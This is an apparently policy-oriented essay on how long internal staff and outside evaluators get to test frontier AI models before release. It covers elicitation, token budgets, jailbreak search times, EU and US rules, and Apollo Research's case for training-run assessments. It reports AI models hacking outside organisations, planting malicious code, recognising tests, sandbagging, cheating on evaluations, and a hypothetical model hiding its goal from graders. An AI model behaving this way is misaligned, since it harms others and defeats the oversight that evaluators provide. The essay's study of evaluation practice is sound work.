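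The article quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Employees with direct knowledge of the models also feared that executives would put profit before safety. But none of the sources said how many days the safety teams had with any model.

Some employees have also spoken under their own names. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the 70 public comments that signers added. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expected significantly riskier models every couple of weeks and worried that safety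 work would fall behind. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition led all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks.

These people were supporting a political statement, so they had reason to stress the danger of speed. Even so, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace was not yet dangerous, but that it put pressure on labs to cut corners on safety. Perez's "more time" seems to mean time for research on unsolved problems, which could take years, so an extra two weeks before each release would do little to help.

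In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, as its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause had delayed the release of its Astra model by some weeks, and that the company then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe.

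OpenAI can move a launch date when it thinks the danger is serious enough, but it did so here only after a break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber attacks, at which its policy required a pause. It used much of the delay to secure its training systems. The episode is therefore weak evidence that staff get enough time to test an ordinary release.

### How far to trust these accounts

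Eight people is a small number for a company that already had close to 1,800 employees in late 2024, though far fewer would have known how the safety tests went. People with a grievance are more likely to call a journalist, and some of the eight may have spoken to more than one newspaper. Most were anonymous, so readers can't tell how close each was to the work. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept its promises. Testers may therefore not have known how long their colleagues had, even if some had five days and others five weeks.

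Confidentiality agreements probably keep some complaints out of the press. The sources for Fortune's report on GPT-4o asked for anonymity because they feared breaching their agreements. There is no comparable testimony about the length of tests at Google, Meta or xAI. Staff there may have had enough time, or they may not have spoken to journalists.

The main facts are fairly secure because OpenAI conceded them. Its representative confirmed that GPT-4o was tested in a single week, and in 2025 the company accepted that testing periods had become shorter. People disagree about whether the tests were still good enough, and anonymous impressions can't settle that. But those impressions are the only direct view of haste inside a developer, since system cards rarely report how long staff spent on their tests or whether they asked for more time.

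The accounts also suggest that insiders and outsiders can both be short of time, contrary to an assumption behind many comparisons that when one group has little time, the other has enough. If an outside evaluator had received the finished GPT-4o on the same day as OpenAI's preparedness team, it too would have had about nine days. It might have learned less in that period, because a team working 20-hour days has little time to answer an outsider's questions.

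## Whether more time changes what is found and what is done about it

Critics of rushed testing assume that testers would find more if they had more time. The closest thing to a natural experiment on this is METR's 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1-preview. METR had six days with the model before its release, and twelve with o1-mini, a smaller model from the same family. It found that neither did better than the best public model it had already tested, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on what either could do.

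METR's scores were still changing when its time ran out. They had risen after slight work on the scaffold, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and half of its 60 failures come from faults that a better scaffold would remove, its true score could be as high as 70. A developer needs that higher number to decide whether the model is safe to release, but testers can't know it until they have fixed the faults.

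METR's later work doesn't show what two more weeks would have changed. Its January 2025 follow-up dealt with an early checkpoint of the full o1, a different model. METR also measured o1-preview again, using the time-horizon method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR slightly modified its usual scaffold for o1 and o1-preview, and ran each model about eight times on each task. Because the tasks and scaffold had both changed, a different score couldn't be attributed to extra time alone.

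Changing the tasks can by itself change a model's score. When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and switched to different testing software. The estimates for the same models changed somewhat.

### What extra effort adds

Studies of elicitation come closer to an answer, because they keep the model fixed and vary the work that goes into testing it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes one in which researchers spent two weeks improving the scaffold of a leading model. The model's success rate on AISI's cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the new scaffold, it also needed only about 13% as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) to reach a 25% success rate. It isn't quite clear whether AISI measured the 10-point gain on tasks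 separate from those it used to improve the scaffold. If it didn't, the figure is probably somewhat too high.

METR's whole evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks, so an evaluator who did this much tuning would finish just as the access ended. Much of the work also needs repeating for each model. AISI writes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have.

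Other people continue this work after a release. AISI compared models in a basic scaffold with agents that used the best scaffolds built elsewhere, on a public set of programming tasks. Historically, even the newest model in a basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. The difference was largest in late 2024, when a good scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and it has since narrowed. An evaluator with a few days and a simple scaffold may therefore report less ability than users soon get from the model.

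Some of the effort takes money more than days. Evaluators usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), AISI and Irregular raised these limits. AISI's agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, which can be written as:

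s(T) = s₀ + k × log₂(T/T₀)

Here s₀ is the success rate at a budget of T₀ tokens, s(T) is the rate at a larger budget T, and k is the gain per doubling. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times, so k would be about 5.4 percentage points. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern in seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, with no sign of a plateau.

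The token budget can change a headline result a great deal. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimated the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from a larger budget than older ones did, so testing with a fixed budget misses more ability with each generation.

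An evaluator with enough money can fix much of this within a short testing period. The average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Running 78 tasks ten times each would cost about $7,800 at the average price. More days would help an evaluator who had to stop runs early or kept reaching a usage cap. They would also help with the longest attempts, because an agent has to work through the steps in sequence and extra computers don't speed that up.

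Bigger budgets don't always help. On a set of healthcare questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. Gains seem strongest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, but METR's results suggest they may not continue for all programming tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that scores may also level off because of the test's rules, such as a ban on second attempts, rather than the model's limits.

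Testing has no obvious stopping point. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that a model's results can always be improved further. It cites researchers who raised a model's score on a set of cyber tests by up to 20 times, partly by letting the model use tools and reason step by step. A cautious evaluator could aim to put in more skilled effort than any likely attacker, but Google DeepMind thinks this would probably be excessive. AISI is working on a more practical rule based on whether a model's results have stopped improving. Six days with o1-preview were too few by that standard.

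### Hours needed to get past safeguards

The time needed to test safeguards is easier to measure, because an attack either works or it doesn't. AISI's experts look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work for a wide range of forbidden requests, and AISI has published how long some of these searches took. AISI's Xander Davies gave two more figures in *State of Jailbreaks*, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported one for GPT-5.5.

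| Safeguards tested | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Earlier of two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two models, biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Biological misuse, in the talk by Davies | About 5 hours |
| Other harmful requests, in the same talk | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, cyber misuse | 6 hours |

AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. All the searches in the table fit within one working day, so a three-day window was long enough to show that these safeguards could fail. A developer might then need several rounds of repair and retesting, which the table leaves out.

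The second model took about 40 times as much expert effort as the first. Another increase of that size would bring the search to about 280 hours, or seven weeks for one expert, and short testing windows would then become a serious obstacle. There is no steady trend yet, since GPT-5.5 came later and took six hours, though for a different kind of misuse. AISI found almost no link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort the developer has put into defences.

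Each of these figures also comes from a single search. A lucky tester may find in six hours an attack that would usually take thirty.

### A simple model of the search

Suppose that a flaw takes *m* tester-hours to find on average, and that testers are equally likely to find it in any hour, however long they have already looked. The chance that they still haven't found it then shrinks by the same proportion every hour. Their chance of finding it within *h* hours is:

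P(found) = 1 − e^(−h/m)

If a flaw takes an average of 200 hours of work to find, four people who each work three 8-hour days put in 96 hours and have a 38% chance of finding it. If they work for 20 days, they put in 640 hours and have a 96% chance. The table adds an easier and a harder flaw, and shows how the chances change if the team loses 40 of its hours to set-up.

| Average time to find the flaw | 3 days | 3 days, less set-up | 20 days | 20 days, less set-up |
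|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 99% | 94% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 hours | 38% | 24% | 96% | 95% |
| 2,000 hours | 5% | 3% | 27% | 26% |

The longer window makes the most difference for the flaw of medium difficulty, because the team will probably find the easy flaw and miss the hard one whether it has three days or 20. Set-up takes up 42% of three days' work but only 6% of 20 days' work, so an evaluator who already has a working connection and a suitable scaffold can get much more out of three days.

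If a model has five independent flaws that each take an average of 200 hours to find, the team has less than a 1% chance of finding all five in three days and an 81% chance in 20 days, ignoring set-up time. This supports Charnock and colleagues' argument for longer testing windows.

The formula also shows how much a failed search rules out. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Claude Fable 5.1 without finding a working attack on that model alone. A search that long has only about a 5% chance of missing an attack that takes 25 hours to find on average, so there probably isn't one that easy to find. But it has a 69% chance of missing an attack that takes 200 hours. These estimates are rough, since some of the 74 hours were presumably automated.

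Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, derive an expression of the same form, but over the severity of a danger instead of hours of work. In the simplest case, where tests are equally sensitive at every level of severity, it becomes:

P(crossing detected) = 1 − e^(−r(y − y*))

Here *y* is how dangerous the model really is, *y\** is the threshold that matters, and *r* is the sensitivity of the tests. Tests will probably miss a model that has only just crossed the threshold, and insensitive tests will detect it only once it is well past. Bova and colleagues concede that this will usually be hard to quantify for real tests.

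The search formula also relies on simplified assumptions. Nobody knows *m* for an undiscovered flaw. Testers learn about a model as they work, which makes later hours more productive than the formula implies, but they also find the easy flaws first, which slows the search for the rest. Four people may try the same ideas, so their hours can count for less than four times one person's. If the developer replaces the checkpoint halfway through testing, the earlier hours may count only partly towards the released version.

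The formula fails most seriously when the testers' methods can't reveal a flaw, because the chance of finding it stays at zero however many hours they work.

### Problems that extra days don't solve

A model that recognises tests can hide a flaw in this way, so Apollo Research needed new experiments, not more runs, to assess Claude Opus 4.6. An agent can also learn about who is testing it. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a computer environment closed off from other systems). Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of its operators was, and when AISI had done some of its research. Engineers need time to remove such clues, but they can do much of that work before a new model arrives.

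AISI has also studied how to catch sandbagging. By the time of its 2025 trends report, it had not seen a model sandbag unprompted, but some could when told to. AISI tried monitors that read a model's outputs and reasoning, and probes that look for signs of sandbagging in its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at all levels of difficulty, while the monitors got worse as the tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a complex task, possibly because it is hard to tell deliberate failure from a genuine mistake.

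Most outside evaluators couldn't use the probes anyway, because they have only black-box access, which means they can send requests and read the answers but can't examine the model's internals (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Evaluators can also lack information. METR could have tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for months without confirming OpenAI's statement that no training had encouraged the model to hide relevant information. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites limited information and limited time together as reasons to question how strong outside findings are.

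Some tests also become too easy as models improve. In May 2026, AISI wrote that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of its cyber collections, even with a small token budget. The longest of those tasks would take a person 12 hours. Another month with the same tasks would only have confirmed the high scores. Cheating, which spoiled METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, is also widespread. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

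Extra days help people find out why a model passed or failed. The main figures AISI reports from its pre-release tests are pass rates. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a paper by AISI researchers, warns that pass rates can hide software bugs and give little information about how a model reached its result. Staff can find such problems by reading transcripts, which is slow.

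But an evaluator also needs enough staff to use the time it is given. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that, because of limited capacity, METR may measure a public model long after its release or not at all. Developers set no deadline for tests of public models, so this delay is due to METR's own limited resources. Longer testing periods before release could make the shortage worse if each one occupied the same few people for longer.

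### Whether preparation and AI can shorten testing

Evaluators can do part of the work before they get a model. The AI Security Institute calls its version "preregistration". Staff design the experiments, get them reviewed and approved, and draft the report of results before anyone connects the new model. They still have to tune prompts and tools to the model once it arrives, but they have fewer decisions left to make under pressure. The institute has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the one to be released, though it acknowledges that nobody has settled how similar the two need to be.

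AI models can take over some of the tuning. *AI4AI at Test-Time* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scaffolds for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports these results as Opus 4.7 put more reasoning into the job:

| Reasoning effort of the model writing the scaffold | Average accuracy of the weaker model |
|---|---|
| Low | 71.1% |
| Medium | 79.3% |
| High | 80.7% |
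| Extra high | 85.6% |

AISI's researchers spent two weeks on a similar job, so evaluators could save a good deal of time this way. However, extra rounds of trial runs did not predict a better scaffold, so someone still needs to judge when automated tuning is working. The experiment also used a strong model to help a weaker one, whereas the best model available to build a scaffold for a new frontier model is often weaker than the model under test. The evaluator could let the new model write its own scaffold, but would then have to trust it to do the job properly.

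AISI has released tools for other parts of the work. Optstop ends a series of runs once the estimate is precise or stable enough, and Transect helps people follow an agent's actions and decide which parts of a transcript to read closely. AISI has also automated part of the search for jailbreaks. In the search formula, such tools increase the number of tester-hours per day. If software did the equivalent of 640 tester-hours in three days, the team would have the same 96% chance of finding the medium flaw as in 20 days. This holds only if the software tries as wide a variety of ideas as people would, which is doubtful for new kinds of danger.

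AI-run testing also creates work. AISI's agents took their unauthorised actions, including the attempt to plant malicious code, during what AISI called a routine cyber evaluation. In October 2026 AISI was still describing unfinished security work. Automation will probably make repeated tests much shorter, but help less with studies that involve human participants or tests that nobody has designed yet. It may not narrow the gap between developers and outside evaluators, because developers can use the same methods with more computing power and deeper access.

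### Whether developers act on the findings

A finding can't change a release unless the developer has time to act on it. OpenAI had six days between METR's first results on GPT-5 and the launch. That would be just enough time for a four-day repair and a two-day retest, if the first repair worked.

GPT-5.5 shows why it matters to test again after safeguards are updated. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made several updates after AISI's experts got past the model's cyber safeguards in six hours. A configuration problem then prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and no outsider established whether the updates worked. OpenAI had more time to deal with SecureBio's findings on the same model, because SecureBio's access ended on 9 April, 14 days before the publication date of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System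 Card* (2026).

The problem continues after release because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a new assessment. An update can make an evaluator's findings out of date, whether it fixes a problem or introduces one.

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of company responses on a larger scale. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about a named model or developer that might point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. They judged that 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

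For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

This standard is strict, so the 86% can include findings that companies acted on without saying so publicly. A developer may keep a fix quiet to avoid advertising a weakness or because a confidentiality agreement covers the work. If developers had quietly dealt with half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, and that is a problem in itself because neither the public nor the evaluator can check an undisclosed repair.

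The Belfer Center figures also don't compare findings that arrived two days before a release with findings that arrived two months before, so they can't show directly whether companies fix more problems when they have more time to react. However, some of the findings were years old by the time of the study, so companies had had plenty of time to report a response, even if a newer model had since replaced the one tested. Too little time before release is therefore unlikely to explain most of the lack of reported responses.

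Governments did not often act where companies had not. Casper and colleagues documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that companies could act more consistently if there were formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and doing follow-up checks.

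## Written standards for how long outside testing should last

Two texts from 2025 specify how long testers should have with a new model: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems. Both give 20 business days, but neither makes it a strict minimum.

### The rule in the European code

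The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The code describes one way to fulfil the duties.

Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) lists what a team needs to evaluate a model. Besides access, information, computing power and staff, the developer must give the team time to design or adapt its tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives an example: "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

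The 20-day figure is only an example, so the developer's duty is to allow enough time. A developer that allows ten days can argue that ten were enough for its model, while one that uses a new method on a serious risk may have to allow more than 20. Charnock and colleagues sometimes call the 20 days a requirement, which goes further than the wording. The drafters chose not to fix a testing period, although they set firm deadlines elsewhere. For example, a developer must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market.

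Of the five measures of time, the rule comes closest to working time. It counts time spent designing tests, which evaluators can partly do before they get the model, so a developer might try to count days when the evaluator had no access. The rule sets no reaction time and no separate period for the final version. Tests of an earlier checkpoint can count, because developers don't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. The code requires adequate staffing but sets no number of tester-hours, and a developer may accept an outside evaluator's statement that it has enough people.

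### Who has to follow it

The rule covers both internal and external testers. In 2024, before the code existed, OpenAI's preparedness team had about nine days with the finished GPT-4o, well short of 20 business days.

Appendix 3.5 requires developers to have independent outsiders evaluate the model as well, and to give them adequate time. Developers may not store or analyse the outsiders' test inputs and outputs without permission. That protection would have helped METR when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over a connection that could retain its data.

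A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two cases:

- **The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one the developer has already assessed or one that was on sale before the code.** The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.
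- **The developer can't find a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It can then go ahead, but must take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for similar models will rarely apply to a new flagship model, which normally scores higher than the last one. It could cover many smaller models and minor updates, and the developer makes the comparison itself. Under the search rule, a developer without an evaluator would need about eight weeks before release, four for the call and four for the testing, plus time to agree a contract.

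The 20 days also don't apply to every test. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as posted by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, and these need not meet the standards of Appendix 3. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before internal use would probably qualify as one. The full assessment is due before a model goes on the market, so a model that staff use for months but the company never sells might not get one.

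Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes part of the Commission's list. Many signatories have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

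### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the office can evaluate models before release, restrict their sale, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers come from the Act. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a company that hasn't signed the code still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

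The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Companies with the most advanced models got additional questions about their duties on systemic risk. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The AI Office could therefore learn how long outside evaluators had with each model, but Virkkunen didn't say whether it had asked for the number of days.

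The first dispute concerns an earlier stage. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Lawyers told reporters that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, traces the problem to the Act's definitions, which exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

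If the lawyers are right, the AI Office could insist on proper testing before a sale but could do little about a dangerous model still in development. METR objected that even four weeks before release was too late for some risks, and that objection would also apply to the law.

The AI Office is also short-staffed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The code's lead drafters had called for 100 in the AI safety unit. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in Europe of the pace and resources of enforcement.

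Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, but nobody holds them accountable for these decisions or requires them to disclose that they made them. Giving an evaluator three days is one such decision. The paper argues that more staff alone wouldn't close this gap, and proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

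### Rules in the United States and Britain

American law has no equivalent of the 20 days. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, rely mainly on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, and neither sets a minimum testing period. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new frontier model. A developer could comply by disclosing that outsiders tested the model for three days or not at all.

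According to the same Chinese commentary, an Illinois law lists both development and deployment among the activities it regulates. But the main disclosure duties in the state laws apply at deployment, and the laws cover earlier stages only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and annual outside audits. A yearly audit can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a set number of days with each model.

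At the federal level, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are for setting up oversight and don't specify how long anyone must test a model. The January standards could still include a testing period, but an auditor can review a company's internal controls without testing a model.

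A rule on the length of testing only helps evaluators that have access to the models, and Britain's AI Security Institute needs the companies' consent to get it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that neither company would give the institute its new models to test. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. Refusing the institute would not in itself breach the European code, because developers can choose any qualified independent evaluator.

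### The case for four weeks

According to AEF-1, as miclchen quotes it, "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation of a substantially new system. This is narrower than the European rule because it leaves out modest updates. AEF-1's figure may come from the code, so their agreement isn't necessarily independent evidence that 20 is the right number.

Charnock and colleagues give the fullest argument for longer access. They expect evaluators with three weeks or less to find only obvious weaknesses, because the evaluators have to rely on existing tools such as public benchmarks. With 20 business days or more, evaluators can also design tests for the particular model and repeat runs to get reliable statistics. A rushed test can exaggerate a danger or miss one, and the extra time can correct both kinds of error.

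They propose three levels of access, which combine time with what evaluators can do and know:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests and answers, with written reasoning, checkpoints and a version without safety training | Minimal, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
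| 2 | Also further training on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities behind each answer | Substantial | At least 20 business days | A large increase in ability |
| 3 | Also a full view of the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | A release that depends on the results |

The levels don't fully fit their own analysis. They write that evaluators at the lowest level lack time to design tests or repeat runs, but that level includes 20 days, which they elsewhere consider enough for both. Poor access and information explain that level's limits better than lack of time does.

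The scheme is most useful for showing how time, access and information depend on each other. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model picks a harmful answer to a multiple-choice question. If it can only send the question and read the reply, it has to repeat the question many times. The number of runs needed for a 95% margin of error of *e* is about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

If the true rate, *p*, is 30% and the evaluator wants an estimate within 5 percentage points, it needs about 320 runs. If the developer reveals the probability the model gives to each answer, the evaluator can read off the 30% in a single run. Deeper access can save time in this way, but not for a task in which an agent takes hundreds of steps.

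More information can save time too, because it helps evaluators understand their results sooner. But if a developer hands over hundreds of pages for a one-week test, evaluators can use little of it. Evaluators also need time to use deeper access. And to find some flaws, such as a hidden backdoor (a secret trigger that changes a model's behaviour), they may need to see inside the model no matter how long the test lasts.

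None of this shows that 20 days is a natural threshold. In the earlier example of four testers and a flaw that takes 200 hours to find on average, their chance of finding it rises from 38% after 3 days to 80% after 10, 91% after 15 and 96% after 20. For a flaw like this, a 15-day rule would probably do almost as much good as a 20-day one, and testers would usually miss a much harder flaw even with 20 days.

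### Recent practice against the 20 days

Most published testing times are well below the figure. The table counts weekdays, so it can slightly overstate business days when there is a public holiday.

| Model | Outside tester | Weekdays | Share of 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | 17, up to its preliminary results | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 | 50% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 9, up to its preliminary report | 45% |
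| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | Probably 6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 | 15% |

GPT-5 comes closest to meeting the standard, with a lead time of 20 weekdays. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, the day the Commission published the code. Whether OpenAI met the standard depends on whether the last three weekdays count, and they should if METR was still testing or analysing results then. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the lead time was 11 weekdays, only five of them after the bug notice.

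Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. That seems right for dedicated evaluations, though not for red-teaming programmes such as GPT-4o's.

A low percentage doesn't prove that a developer broke the code. Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table released after enforcement began. Anthropic could argue that ten days were enough for the two questions METR studied, or that the model was similar enough to an earlier one to need no outside evaluation. AISI had already built its tests before its three days with Opus 4.6, and the 20 days are meant to include preparation. But even if AISI had spent two more weeks preparing, the total would be only 13 days.

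### Objections to a minimum period

Developers' most obvious objection to four weeks of testing is that it could delay a release, which they can avoid by letting outsiders start while the developer is still using and improving the model. Anthropic's staff used versions of Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement. That period included 30 weekdays, enough for a 20-weekday evaluation. Frequent releases are harder to accommodate. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 came out 15 weekdays apart, so two 20-weekday evaluations would have overlapped, and an evaluator with few staff might have had to choose which model to test.

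Longer testing also takes up the developer's staff time, because somebody has to set up secure access, answer questions and supervise. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person for each evaluation, so that the two sides spend less time negotiating. They accept that the people with the right experience may be too busy to help. The demand on staff should fall as the two sides reuse the same arrangements for each new model.

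The risk of leaks is a weaker argument against more time, because that risk depends more on how deep the access is than on how long it lasts. An evaluator that sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out details of its design. One that tests several companies' models could accidentally carry know-how between them. But an evaluator that can only send requests and read answers probably learns few secrets in its fourth week that it couldn't have learned in its first. For deeper access, Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, records of everything an evaluator opens, and connections that keep the model on the developer's servers. Some of the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large-scale use.

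A harder problem is that the model may change during the four weeks, and Charnock and colleagues offer no specific remedy for this. One option is to divide the period, for example into 15 days with a late checkpoint and five with the release version, much as METR did on a smaller scale with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This works better for testing a model's abilities than its behaviour. It also requires the developer to stop changing the model a week before release, even if that means delaying an improvement to its safeguards.

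Finally, a fixed number of days can be too long for a small update and too short for a new kind of danger. The European code allows for this through exceptions and flexible wording, and the Frontier Model Forum goes further by recommending outside assessments only "where appropriate". But this flexibility leaves the decision with the developer, which is what critics object to. A reasonable compromise would be to keep 20 business days as the normal period and require any developer that allows less to publish the number of days and its reasons. A minor update could still go out quickly, and the public would know if a major new model had only three days of outside testing.

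## Evaluators who work inside the companies for months

In 2026, some developers began letting outside evaluators study their internal models and records for weeks or months, sometimes in the developer's offices. These stays are the closest thing to a field test of giving outsiders the kind of time that staff have. The effect of the extra time is hard to separate from other changes, because the evaluators also got deeper access and more information, and they asked different questions.

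### Why more days before release would not be enough

In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It gave three reasons why such tests fall short:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. A misaligned model might start running inside the company without permission, or corrupt the training of its successor.
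- Risk often depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether monitoring covers every internal use.
- Models may recognise that they are in a test.

An evaluator given forty extra days with a finished model would learn little about what the model did on the company's systems two months earlier, or how staff responded.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a more technical version of the argument. A scheming model can escape detection if it misbehaves only when nobody will notice and if testers can't follow its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. A model may develop both traits during training.

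Suppose that halfway through training, a model writes that it should please its graders so that they won't change its goals. The developer notices, adds examples of more acceptable reasoning and continues training. The finished model no longer writes such things, but the correction may have removed the goal or only taught the model not to mention it, and tests of the finished model might not show which. An evaluator who had seen the halfway checkpoint and the record of the correction would at least know to check whether the goal remained.

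Apollo Research proposes three kinds of access:

- **Checkpoint tests.** Evaluators test versions from different points in training, or the developer runs the evaluators' tests and returns the results. The model's raw reasoning could help a competitor copy it, but only in bulk, so the developer can limit how much data leaves its computers.
- **Data inspections.** Evaluators examine the training examples, the tasks and the model's attempts at them. They need to know a good deal about the developer's methods to understand this material.
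- **Process reviews.** The developer gives evaluators a log of the problems it saw during training and what it changed in response. Nobody yet knows how many such corrections are too many.

All of this can happen alongside training, so Apollo Research doesn't expect it to delay releases.

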